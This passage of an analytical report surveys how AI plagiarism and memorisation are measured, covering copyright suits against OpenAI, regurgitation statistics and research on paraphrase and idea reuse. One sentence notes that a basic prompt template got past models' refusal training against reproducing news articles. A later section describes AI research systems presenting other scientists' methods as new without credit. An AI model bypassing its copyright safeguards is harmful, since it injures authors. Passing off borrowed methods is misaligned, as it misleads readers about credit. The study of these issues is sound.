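| The authors | 8.2 million Copilot conversations | 30 matching words from the books | 24 responses (0.00029%) | Microsoft |
| The news publishers | Size not stated for each publisher | Text from that publisher's articles; minimum length not stated | 0.000002% to 0.00011%, depending on the publisher | OpenAI |

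Two separate counts both happen to be 24. OpenAI's expert found 24 matches with news articles, and Shawn Shan, the authors' expert, counted 24 Copilot responses that matched books. Microsoft cites Shan's count.

Most of the matches were short. Twelve of the 14 book matches in OpenAI's count had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. OpenAI also says that no match was more than 0.017 per cent of a book. That looks like a mistake, because a book would need more than 700,000 words, over twice the length of *A Game of Thrones*, for 122 words to be so small a share. The longest verbatim matches OpenAI reports for news articles had 29 and 43 words.

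The percentages look tiny partly because they are shares of all conversations, on every subject. A request for a recipe, for example, is unlikely to produce text from a John Grisham novel. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) says the publishers conceded that more than 99.99 per cent of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with their claims about outputs. That leaves fewer than 2,000, and 24 instances would be more than 1 per cent of those. This estimate is very rough because the concession was not a precise count, but it shows how much the percentage depends on the choice of denominator. The absolute numbers also matter, because at the rate OpenAI's expert found for news, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 instances.

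The publishers' rates cannot be compared with one another either. The Intercept, a news site, had a rate of 0.000002 per cent, which would be less than half a conversation in 20 million, so its expert must have searched a larger sample. The publishers also own very different numbers of articles. The *New York Times* alone is suing over about 6 million, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication.

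These results are consistent with the much higher rates that Aerni and colleagues found in ordinary use, because Shan searched for 30-word strings from any of 212 books, while Aerni and colleagues counted far shorter strings from anywhere on the web. A chatbot could fill its answers with short borrowed phrases and still have a rate close to zero by Shan's method.

The publishers dispute that the 20 million conversations are a fair sample. In The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026), they allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations, or compressed them so that nobody could search them, and replaced millions of the logs the publishers had requested. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. Even a fair sample might miss some copying, because users can delete their conversations. A proposed order in the U.S.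 District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Daily News LP v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) mentions the court's suggestion that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete theirs.

OpenAI also runs a filter that checks ChatGPT's output against training passages that proved easy to regurgitate in the company's own tests. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs from before it introduced the filter. Together with the original 20 million, these make 108 million, so the authors' larger sample probably includes them. If so, the authors' expert surprisingly found fewer matches per conversation than OpenAI's expert. But the two used different methods, so their figures can't be used to measure the filter's effect.

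One claim in the filings was about credit. US law forbids people to intentionally remove an author's name or copyright notice from a work if they have reason to know that this will help conceal infringement. The publishers say OpenAI did this when it prepared their articles for training. OpenAI denies any such intention. Its expert examined 68 alleged regurgitations from the two sides' reports and concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. This is a reasonable answer to a charge of concealment, but it is less reassuring about plagiarism, since the people who later read Carl's article don't see what he typed into the chatbot.

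### What targeted prompting produced

Both sides also tried to make the models reproduce the plaintiffs' works.

| Expert hired by | Test | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompts about 710 random news articles, giving more than 68,000 outputs | No regurgitation | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | More than 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 news articles | An average of 2.3% of each article | OpenAI |
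| Three of the news publishers | More than 250 million prompts, using non-public models and special settings | Parts of under 2.6% of their articles; on average, under 4.4% of the text of each | OpenAI |
| The authors | About 5.3 million attempts, using passages from the books as prompts | Regurgitation in 0.53% of attempts; longest passage 1,899 words | OpenAI |

Microsoft says the authors tested the model by giving it passages hundreds of words long and looking for 30-word matches. OpenAI does not give a minimum length for any of the tests on news articles.

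A success rate of 0.53 per cent still means about 28,000 successful attempts. The *Times* alone is suing over about 6 million articles, so just under 2.6 per cent of the three publishers' articles could be more than 150,000 articles.

On the other hand, 4.4 per cent of an 800-word article is about 35 words, too few to substitute for reading it. The authors' expert obtained only three passages longer than 300 words, all from one of Martin's books, and OpenAI says the expert's techniques don't work in ChatGPT itself. If someone has to supply hundreds of words of a book to get 30 back, a court using Lemley and Cooper's test might well decide that extraction wasn't straightforward. But that decision would be only about the models in these cases, which are OpenAI's from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, the newest dating from 2024.

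The plaintiffs have made little evidence public to counter these figures. Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) says that the models reproduce the plaintiffs' work to users, but redactions hide most of the evidence. It does quote an OpenAI presentation saying that the training objective made its "models want to regurgitate" text. Nearly all the public numbers from the plaintiffs' experts therefore come from their opponents' briefs, and OpenAI's lawyers had a strong incentive to choose the ones that looked smallest.

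Stein had not ruled by late October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). He may send some of these questions to trial.

### The dispute over summaries

None of these searches would have counted the summary of *A Game of Thrones* that Stein considered in 2025 unless it contained a long enough string from the novel. Even if an expert found no verbatim copying in 20 million conversations, that would not answer the authors' complaint about summaries.

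OpenAI responds to that complaint mainly by arguing that summaries don't reduce authors' sales. It says the summaries the authors have found are short and general, like those on Wikipedia, and that Martin's own website links to sites with chapter-by-chapter summaries of his books. It adds that nobody who wanted to read Jonathan Franzen's 576-page novel *The Corrections* would settle for a short summary.

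That is convincing for a few paragraphs about a long novel, but less so for a retelling of every chapter or a summary of a short work whose appeal depends on a twist. Whether a summary infringes also depends on how much of the original's invented detail it contains, as Hand's argument implies, and a court can determine that only by comparing the events and characters.

The parties also disagree about what the models learn from books. Authors Guild says that OpenAI encoded characters and turns of phrase in its models, and treats both as protected expression. Microsoft says that training moves "up and away from particular expression to ideas". Plots and characters are more abstract than a book's sentences but more specific than its general themes, and the two sides dispute whether they count as expression or ideas.

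The publishers have a harder case. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the defendants' tools can recite the newspaper's articles, closely summarise them and mimic their style. Copyright protects neither style nor facts. OpenAI's examples of facts that nobody owns include the new iPhone's battery life of 24 hours and 31 minutes.

This example also shows that copyright law leaves out credit for findings. A figure that exact presumably comes from somebody's test, and the result is the tester's contribution. ChatGPT can legally repeat the figure without permission, but a writer who presented it as the result of her own test would be taking credit for someone else's work.

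OpenAI says that when ChatGPT searches the web, it answers in its own words, links to its sources, and limits how many words it takes from each. The links could give the tester credit, but the word limit doesn't protect the tester's result, which can be repeated in a few words.

### Whether lawsuits explain the focus on exact words

Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, so companies have strong financial reasons to measure verbatim copying. A long exact match is also much easier to show a jury than a borrowed plot. Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024) built *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* around the *Times* lawsuit and measured how readily models reproduced news articles verbatim. They found that GPT and Claude models used refusal training and filters to prevent this, and that a basic prompt template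 got around the refusal training.

Lawsuits can also affect which evidence anyone sees. When the publishers asked for the 20 million conversations, OpenAI (2025) proposed finding the potentially relevant ones partly by n-gram matching, a search for shared runs of words. On its own, that search would have missed a conversation that reworded an entire article.

But the focus on exact words is older than the lawsuits. Sorokina and colleagues searched for seven-word strings in 2006, and Carlini and colleagues published their prefix–suffix test in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The lawyers seem to have borrowed from the researchers. The New York Times (2023) produced the hundred examples of copied articles submitted with its original complaint by giving GPT-4 the first part of each article and comparing the continuation with the published text. So Bouville's explanation, that people look for copied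 words because a computer can find them, accounts for the origin of these tests better than copyright law does.

Legal risk is also a poor explanation for considering only exact copies. After Stein's October 2025 ruling, a company worried about lawsuits from novelists would have good reason to test how closely its chatbot retells their plots.

A company might also have a reason not to measure how closely its chatbot retells novels, because it could end up having to give the results to the novelists' lawyers. The publishers in this case asked the court to make OpenAI produce its internal evaluations of how it used their work. The court refused, but left them free to ask again.

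## How paraphrase and idea-level reuse is measured

A search for shared strings misses reworded text, so a test for paraphrases or borrowed ideas has to compare the meanings of two passages. Lee, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, made one of the first large attempts to do this for language models. They studied GPT-2, which was already old, because it was the latest OpenAI model whose training data had a public copy.

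"Do Language Models Plagiarize?" looked for three kinds of copying. Verbatim plagiarism repeats words exactly. Paraphrase plagiarism swaps in synonyms, reorders words, or translates a sentence into another language and back. Idea plagiarism restates the main content of a passage at a different length, for example by condensing a paragraph into a sentence.

This last category is much narrower than taking someone's idea. It would include a short summary of the gull study, but probably not the sentence advising councils to clear nests earlier, which applies the study's finding without summarising it. Most of what Lee and colleagues call idea plagiarism is paraphrase-level reuse of longer passages. Some of the same researchers later used a clearer name, "summarisation", for the third category in *PlagBench* (Lee, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025).

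### Searching for reworded text

Their detection program works in five steps:

1. A search engine ranks about eight million training documents by the words they share with the generated text, and keeps the top ten.
2. The program compares the sentences of the generated text with those of the ten documents and pairs up the ones that use similar words.
3. It joins neighbouring pairs into longer passages, and discards any match with fewer than 150 characters on either side.
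4. It labels each match. A verbatim match needs at least 256 identical characters in a row, and an idea match is one in which one passage looks like a summary of the other.
5. It accepts a paraphrase only if a second language model agrees that at least one pair of sentences means the same thing, and if the names, dates and numbers in that pair are identical.

Lee and colleagues added the fifth step after checking 200 results by hand and finding that only about half of the supposed paraphrases were real. The earlier version had often counted sentences as paraphrases even when they differed in a number or a date.

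The stricter program would not find the gull paraphrase, which is only 128 characters long and has "seven days" where the original has "a week". On a labelled set of GPT-2 outputs, it found 87 per cent of the verbatim copies and 78.5 per cent of the paraphrases, but only 30 per cent of the idea matches.

The table shows how many of 10,000 generated documents contained each kind of match. Three of the models were further trained on patents, COVID-19 papers or scientific abstracts. All results use a common setting in which the model picks each token at random from the 40 most likely.

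| Model | Compared with | Verbatim | Paraphrase | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Web pages | 0.65% | 0.32% | 0.38% |
| GPT-2 with patents | Web pages | 0% | 1.71% | 1.61% |
| GPT-2 with patents | Patents | 0% | 0.02% | 0% |
| GPT-2 with COVID-19 papers | Web pages | 0% | 0.79% | 1.22% |
| GPT-2 with COVID-19 papers | COVID-19 papers | 0.46% | 5.48% | 4.85% |
| GPT-2 with abstracts | Web pages | 0% | 0% | 0.01% |
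| GPT-2 with abstracts | Abstracts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training GPT-2 on patents nearly eliminated its verbatim copying from the web but made paraphrase and idea matches several times more common. If those paraphrase and idea matches are real, this is direct evidence that a verbatim score can't substitute for the other two.

Some of the matches counted as idea plagiarism may not be plagiarism. In the example Lee and colleagues give, the patent model describes a system that chooses advertisements according to a user's behaviour, and the matching web page contains a patent claim about doing much the same with news items. Many companies have patented versions of this idea in the same legal language. When Lee and colleagues checked their improved program by hand, only 62 per cent of the idea matches were correct. They also report a figure of 99 per cent, but every pair in that test set was plagiarised,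 so the program had no unplagiarised pairs to flag by mistake.

The study presents its rates as a lower bound because the program misses many cases. That is probably right for ideas, even with the false alarms. If 62 per cent of the cases the program flags are real, and it finds 30 per cent of all real cases, the true rate is about twice the reported one. But these error rates come from small samples, and the study has no human baseline to show how often a writer who had copied nothing would match one of the eight million documents.

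### Planting sentences in the training data

Even a real match doesn't show where the model learned the content. Researchers can find out for a model they train themselves, by choosing at random which texts to put in the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this with models of one and eight billion parameters. They inserted some texts once and others up to 256 times, and left some out for comparison.

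For one test, they took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and different wording, and inserted one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. If they had used the gull study, chance would have decided whether the model read the original sentence or the paraphrase. After training, they checked which of the two the model found easier to predict. The measure is called loss, and for a sentence of n tokens it is:

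loss = −(1/n) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

The sentence with the lower loss counts as the model's choice. About half the time, a model with no memory of the wording would choose the sentence it was trained on. Since the insertion was random, training on that sentence must have caused any rate consistently above half.

This test measures memory for wording, although it uses paraphrases. A model that had learned that warm roofs make gulls lay early, but had forgotten the sentence it learned this from, would score 50 per cent. The test is useful because it holds the meaning constant, so a high score can't come from knowing the fact.

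Loss can also detect memorisation that an exact-match test misses. In the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues detected an effect on loss for Wikipedia passages they had inserted four times, but an exact-match measure detected nothing until a passage had appeared 16 times. A company could therefore truthfully say that its model hadn't memorised a passage as measured by exact match, even if it had as measured by loss.

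Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring reuse of content. They inserted biographies of made-up people into the training data, with details such as a birthplace, university and email address, then asked the model for those details. One version of the data repeated each biography exactly, and another contained reworded versions. When the biographies appeared many times, the eight-billion-parameter model trained on the reworded versions was better at recalling details from a name alone.

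Journalists and bloggers restate an important finding in many different ways, so a model could learn the finding very well and still be unable to reproduce a sentence of the original paper. But varied wording doesn't always help a model learn. When Wei and colleagues inserted reworded questions from a well-known exam into the training data, the model still couldn't answer the original questions.

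The largest Hubble training set had 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. Outsiders can't run this kind of experiment on a commercial model because they don't control its training data.

### Inventing facts

In principle, a model can learn an invented fact only from the documents that contain it. For *FictionalQA*, researchers had GPT-4o make up events, outline each one with names, places and other details, and turn the outlines into news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and social media feeds. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the documents, and the researchers tested models only on those GPT-4o couldn't answer without seeing the document.

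One study aimed to separate three kinds of memorisation. It tested for verbatim memorisation by asking a model for the last 50 tokens of a document, and for factual memorisation by using multiple-choice questions about events that the model had encountered only in documents. Stylistic memorisation is roughly the reverse of factual memorisation, because the model reuses a document's formatting or characteristic phrases with different content.

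Verbatim and factual memorisation needed different conditions. Models trained on the outlines, which were plain lists of facts, soon memorised them almost completely but improved less on the questions than models trained on the more varied documents. The set of outlines was much smaller, so the models read each one more often, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the outlines would have ranked first on a test for exact copying and last on a test of what the models had learned.

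The attempt to separate facts from style was less successful. The researchers kept some events out of training altogether, but accuracy on questions about these events rose almost as much as it did for events in the training data. The models may have learned what sort of names and answers GPT-4o tends to invent, or the stories may have overlapped more than the researchers intended. Without the held-out events, the researchers might have attributed the entire improvement to memorised facts.

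### Asking specialists to look for borrowed methods

None of these tests covers the case that worries scientists most, where a model presents another researcher's method as new. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, recruited 13 specialists in language processing to look for this in 50 AI-written research documents. Ten were sample papers from The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. Its makers published it in *Nature* in March 2026, according to UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026). The other 40 were proposals from a system by Si and colleagues, including four published examples and 36 new proposals. That system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, which also generated the new proposals.

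In earlier studies, experts judged how original such proposals were. Gupta and Pruthi instead told their experts to presume plagiarism and search for the source. They then emailed the suspected sources' authors and adjusted the scores based on the replies.

| Score | Meaning | Documents (of 50) | Scores settled with a source's author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers point for point | 9 | 7 |
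| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact correspondence | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 | 0 |

Gupta and Pruthi count scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. Source authors confirmed 12 such documents (24 per cent), and the total rises to 18 (36 per cent) including those whose source authors Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach. Five of the 14 published examples were among the confirmed cases.

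The rubric fits Bouville's criterion well. A proposal that scored 5 would have little left to offer if its whole method were credited to an existing paper, while one that scored 3 might need a citation or two but could still be worth pursuing.

Fifty documents is a small sample. Even if every judgment were correct, 12 cases out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate from about 14 to 37 per cent. The peer reviewers, whose comments the authors published alongside their own replies, raised more serious objections. One pointed out that the experts had examined no human-written proposals, so nobody knows how many of those they would have flagged.

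Gupta and Pruthi responded by having a model search the peer reviews of 990 human-written papers from 2016 and 2017 for complaints of the same kind. The rates at four conferences ranged from 0.8 to 6.3 per cent. This is a poor comparison because ordinary reviewers don't presume plagiarism and may have little time to look for it.

The authors defend the instruction to presume plagiarism by comparing it to looking for bugs in software, where a suspicious reader finds more bugs and can then confirm them. But a programmer can usually confirm a bug by running the program, while deciding whether "a significant portion" of a method came from earlier papers takes judgment, even for the person who wrote those papers.

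Another reviewer noted that Si and colleagues' system looks up relevant papers before it proposes anything, so some of the borrowed methods may have come from papers in the prompt. The study therefore measures how often the whole system reused a method without credit, not how much Claude had memorised. The omission is harder to excuse if the source was in the prompt, because the system could have cited it.

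Automated checks did badly. Si and colleagues' system includes a check that searches an academic database for similar papers and asks Claude to compare them with the proposal. This check rejected only about 1 per cent of proposals, and the documents that scored 5 had all passed a check of this kind.

To test detectors on more examples, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. Each copy had only one source, which should have made detection easy. They tried GPT-4o and Claude with and without a search tool, and gave 36 of the copies to the commercial checker Turnitin and to OpenScholar, a search system covering 45 million papers. No detector was accurate enough unless it was given the source paper, so the main difficulty was finding that paper. Today's models are much better at searching, so a detector built on one might be more accurate.

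### Scoring style and plot under EU law

Expert review is slow, often taking more than an hour per proposal in Gupta and Pruthi's study. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, June 2026) proposes using a language model as the judge for fiction. They argue that European copyright law can protect an author's distinctive choices of voice, character and plot, while most technical safeguards check only for copied wording. The earlier benchmark CopyBench also tests for non-literal copying, but Scharrenberg and Sun's framework is meant to follow legal doctrine.

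It has ten evaluators. Six compare a generated text with a source on writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and the fictional world. The other four check for reasons a similarity might be lawful, such as parody, pastiche, quotation or the use of a stock scene that nobody owns.

Each evaluator divides its question into parts. For narrative voice, the judge compares the two texts on six features, including point of view and the narrator's distance from the characters. It rates the similarity of each feature on a five-step scale from clearly different to nearly identical, then combines the ratings into a score of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Point of view and distance together carry about 45 per cent of the weight.

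Scharrenberg and Sun chose these weights by judgment, drawing on case law and literary theory. They say that legal experts still need to check whether the scores correspond to infringement, so a score of 0.8 is best understood as a reason for a lawyer to read the two texts. Their treatment of stock material relies partly on American cases, including *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, so it isn't purely a test of European law.

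In a test of the framework, further training small Llama 3.2 models on translated historical Dutch literature raised their scores on all six kinds of similarity. An "unlearning" method, which trains a model to stop producing certain text, then lowered the scores but left some similarity.

Models tuned to follow instructions produced text somewhat similar to the books even before the extra training. Their earlier training might have included some of the books, but old novels also share conventions, and a model asked for fiction will use them. The increase in a similarity score after the extra training is therefore much better evidence of copying than the score itself.

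### Scores that reward a shared topic

Many automatic comparisons turn each text into a list of numbers and measure how closely the lists point in the same direction. For lists a and b, the cosine similarity is:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

In the simplest version, each number is the count of a particular word. The program Lee and colleagues used works on the same principle but gives rare words more weight. The table shows the simple counts for the gull sentences, leaving out words like "the" and treating "nest" and "nesting" as the same word. It also includes a new sentence, identical to the original except that the gulls on roofs lay a week *later*.

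| Compared with the original | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| The opposite finding ("later" for "earlier") | 0.95 |
| Paraphrase | 0.42 |
| Idea only (advice to councils) | 0.17 |

The sentence that contradicts the finding scores by far the highest, and the one that reuses it scores the lowest. Newer systems use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The paraphrase should score higher with these systems because "rooftops" and "roofs" are related in meaning. But two papers about when gulls lay their eggs are likely to have similar embeddings even if their findings differ, so a high score may only mean that they share a subject.

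A similarity score is harder to interpret when a tester searches millions of documents, because someone will have written about almost any topic a user asks about, and the program reports the closest match. Before treating a score as suspicious, the tester needs to know how high the closest match usually scores for writing on the same topic that wasn't copied.

### Telling reuse from common knowledge

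Lee and colleagues' example of paraphrase plagiarism is a generated sentence saying that heart disease, diabetes and high blood pressure increase the risk of severe COVID-19. The matching sentence comes from a medical paper, which cites five references for much the same information. The model had trained on 200,000 COVID-19 papers, and many of them must have mentioned these risks. The program found the paper with the most similar wording, but there is no reason to think the model took the information from that paper, or that anyone needed credit for it, since it was common knowledge among doctors.

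Common knowledge may also help explain why the COVID-19 model had the highest rates in the study. On average, the papers in its training data were more than twice as similar to one another as the patents or the abstracts were. Lee and colleagues suggest that this similarity led the model to plagiarise more. The similarity would also make the model more likely to match some paper when it repeated common knowledge in the field.

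A tester measuring verbatim reuse can filter out many clichés by counting how often a string appears elsewhere, as Sorokina and colleagues did. There is no equally simple filter for ideas, because counting how many people have stated an idea requires recognising it in many different wordings, which is the problem the filter was supposed to solve. Lee and colleagues counted how often the text from their paraphrase and idea matches appeared word for word in the training data. The median was zero, but this count doesn't measure how common the ideas were.

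A workable substitute is to ask a specialist whether an idea can be credited to anyone in particular. Gupta and Pruthi's rubric partly does this by reserving its top two scores for methods that come from no more than three papers. It probably excludes common knowledge better than an automatic search does, but it could also miss a system that took small pieces from ten papers. Sorokina and colleagues' search had a similar weakness with the author who copied each description from a different article.

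A model may also arrive at an idea without having read it. Researchers can test for this by training a model without the source and seeing whether the idea still appears. For commercial models, they can use publication dates as a rougher test. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to consider only papers available by April 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ended. If the experts had also checked papers from the following year, and the system had been unable to look those papers up, every match with a later paper would have been a rediscovery. Similar match rates for earlier and later papers would suggest that most matches were coincidences, while a much higher rate for earlier papers would be strong evidence of reuse.

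### When the judges disagree

Experts can reach opposite conclusions about the same work, depending on their task. In Si and colleagues' study, researchers who weren't looking for plagiarism rated the system's proposals as more novel than human ones. When Gupta and Pruthi's experts looked for sources, they found that two of the four proposals Si and colleagues had published borrowed heavily from earlier papers, and the earlier papers' authors agreed.

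The source authors did not always agree with the experts, though. Gupta and Pruthi's figures imply that the experts originally flagged 24 documents and that source authors replied about 18 of them. The source authors lowered the score for 10 of those 18, and for six it fell to 3 or below, so the document no longer counted as plagiarised. These scholars were more lenient than the experts, although Frye warned that scholars tend to see their own ideas everywhere.

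Byeongjun Park, an AI researcher, had a similar experience. According to Briefly's *What counts as plagiarism?*, which quotes a news feature in *Nature*, two researchers in India emailed Park to say that a manuscript by The AI Scientist had used methods from one of his papers without credit. The Intelligent Systems Group (2025), a research group that has evaluated The AI Scientist, reports that Park thought the methods were very close but not close enough to count as plagiarism. By Bouville's criterion, the manuscript could still have needed to cite his paper, but a yes-or-no question about plagiarism would not have captured that.

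Only one expert read each of the 36 new proposals, and the first author of the study was among the experts who scored the published examples. A stronger study would have at least two experts read each document independently, and would include human-written proposals as the missing baseline, without telling the readers which were which. At an hour per reading, 500 documents with two readers each would take about a thousand hours of experts' time.

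A model could do the same work for far less money, but someone would have to check its scores against human ones. Model scores have matched human ones fairly well for stories. Scharrenberg and Sun cite an earlier tool, AIStorySimilarity, whose plot and character scores correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.85. The check would be harder for research ideas as long as the experts and the sources' authors disagree about a third of the suspected cases.

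## Whether reducing exact copying also reduces paraphrase and idea-level reuse

Exact reproduction is the easiest kind of copying to test for. If all kinds of copying rose and fell together, developers could measure only exact reproduction and treat a lower score as evidence that paraphrase and reuse of ideas had also decreased. Otherwise, a company could halve its model's exact-match score while the model paraphrased the same passages as often as before, or more often.

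In most experiments so far, methods that nearly eliminated exact copying did much less about copied plots and restated content.

### Copied sentences and copied plots

In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) compared copied wording with copied plots and characters in fiction. To test for copied wording, they gave a model 200 words from one of 16 copyrighted novels and compared its continuation with the next 50 words of the book. They counted a ROUGE-L score above 0.8 as a copy, which allowed small changes.

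The test for copied plots and characters used study-guide summaries of 118 novels. GPT-4 picked out about twenty main events from each summary. The model being tested received a story opening based on one of those events and had to write an original story from it. A smaller model checked which of the novel's events appeared in the story. A story counted as copying events if it contained more than five of them, and as copying characters if it named more than three from the novel, not counting names given in the prompt.

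The check for names was very accurate, but human readers rejected about a third of the events found by the check for events.

| Model | Near-exact wording | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned to follow instructions | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, told not to copy | 11.0% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, exact matches blocked | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
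| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, tuned to follow instructions | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

All these models are long out of date, but comparing the columns is still useful. The larger Llama 3 model copied more of everything than the smaller one, but near-exact copying rose about fiftyfold and event copying only about threefold. A tester who looked only at wording would have passed the smaller model, although about one in 22 of its "original" stories reused a novel's characters.

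GPT-4 Turbo copied wording a fifth as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it copied events more than twice as often and characters three times as often. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which of the many differences between the models caused this. A novelist worried about a borrowed plot who relied on a test of wording alone would have wrongly judged GPT-4 Turbo to be the safer model.

Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, reduced all three kinds of copying in Llama 3 70B. In Mixtral it reduced copying of wording and characters, but event copying rose from about 23 stories to 35 out of 1,770, which could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for one tuned version of Llama 2 13B, whose event copying rose from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent while its near-exact copying stayed at 0.1 per cent. But tuning also made that model's stories much more fluent,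 and a coherent story may contain more events than a rambling one.

### Blocking exact matches

A more direct approach is to stop a model from writing strings that appear in its training data. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built such a filter, called MemFree decoding, in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token string found in an index of the training text. If so, the model has to use a different token.

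The filter blocks every indexed string, and it made most memorised passages much less like the originals. But the models still produced some text that any reader would call a copy. When the filter blocked the exact wording, a model might misspell a word, change the punctuation or write "&" for "and", and then continue the passage.

Near-copies were common even without a filter. When Ippolito and colleagues counted them along with exact copies, the number of memorised passages rose, and in the worst case it doubled. They chose their cut-off for a near-copy by reading examples, and they warn that it may lead them to count too many passages or too few.

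If a filter removes exact copies from a model's output, the model would score zero on an exact-match test however many near-copies got through, so the test can't show whether the filter also reduces near-copying. A near-exact measure like ROUGE-L would be a better test.

Even ROUGE-L would not detect a copied plot, though. When Chen and colleagues used MemFree on Llama 3 70B, near-exact copying fell by 94 per cent, but copying of events and characters hardly changed. This isn't surprising, because a story can be about an orphan at a school for wizards without repeating ten tokens in a row from *Harry Potter*.

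### Suppressing recall inside the model

In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) tried to interrupt memorised text as a model produces it. They found places where the model predicted the next token much better than a comparison model that had seen less of the same text, and used them to identify a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each step. When the pattern is strong enough as the model writes, their program changes the activations to make the memorised token less likely.

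They tested this on Pythia-2.8B at several strengths. The table shows the share of outputs that copied the original continuation exactly and the share that were similar in meaning but not exact copies. The last column adds the two.

| Strength of the intervention | Exact | Similar but not exact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 30.7% | 84.2% |
| 1 | 24.8% | 35.6% | 60.4% |
| 3 | 14.1% | 29.9% | 44.0% |
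| 30 | 4.6% | 19.8% | 24.4% |

At the weakest setting, exact copying fell by more than half, while similar outputs rose from 30.7 to 35.6 per cent. Overall, the model still reused its sources less. Some of the new similar outputs were probably exact copies until the intervention changed a word or two.

The exact-match test's coverage did get worse. It would have missed 36 per cent of the outputs that were exact or similar before the intervention, 59 per cent at the weakest setting and 81 per cent at the strongest. The number of exact copies becomes a poorer measure of the remaining reuse as a developer does more to reduce exact copying.

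Zhang and colleagues counted an output as similar to the original if the cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings was above 0.8. An output with one wrong comma would meet this loose standard, as would a faithful paraphrase and possibly a different text on the same subject. The figure therefore mixes near-exact copying with paraphrase, and perhaps with text that isn't copied at all.

They call the analysis exploratory and say that their measure can't distinguish content learned from a particular passage from content that just resembles it. In a separate test on Pythia-2.8B with a similarity cut-off of 0.5, exact copying fell from 46.1 to 8.9 per cent and approximate copying from 42.2 to 34.1 per cent. So the rise at the weakest setting is not a general rule, but in both tests exact copying fell much further than approximate copying.

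A better test would check what information an output contains. *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zeng et al., 2023) divides memorisation into verbatim, paraphrase and idea memorisation. For idea memorisation, the output has to reveal something from the training text that wasn't in the prompt. One of the paper's examples is a patient's message that gives her age, height and weight. If the prompt contains only her age and the start of her complaint, a model that adds her height and weight has memorised them. A model that writes "20 years old woman feels bad for a month" has only summarised the prompt. Both outputs might have embeddings close to the original message, even though only the first reveals anything beyond the prompt.

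### Leaving tokens out of training

Developers can also try to prevent memorisation in the first place. Ordinary training adjusts a model to predict every token of a text. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, left some tokens out of the calculation. Their "goldfish loss" is:

loss = −(1/m) × [g₁ log P(x₁) + g₂ log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + gₙ log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

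Here g is 0 for tokens excluded from the loss and 1 for the others, and m is the number of tokens included. The model still receives the excluded tokens as input, but it is never trained to predict them.

Suppose the training data contains the gull sentence and the method ignores the word "heat". When the model later writes "because the roofs hold the", it has not learned the next word from that sentence and may well produce "warmth". The text then no longer matches the original and will probably diverge further, but a reader would still learn that warm roofs make gulls lay early.

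Having to guess some of the tokens makes a long exact copy unlikely. If a model gives each original token a probability of 0.999, it will reproduce 256 tokens in a row 77 per cent of the time. If training ignored every third token and the model guesses those correctly 95 per cent of the time, the chance of doing so falls to about 1 per cent.

The method has to ignore the same tokens each time a passage appears, or the model would eventually learn the whole passage from different copies. Hans and colleagues therefore use the preceding tokens to decide whether to ignore the next one.

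"Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!" trained a seven-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorised 84 of the articles with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss, which leaves one token in four out of the loss calculation. The paper also measured similarity in meaning with BERTScore, which compares embeddings of the words in two texts.

| Training | Exact copies | BERTScore |
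|---|---|---|
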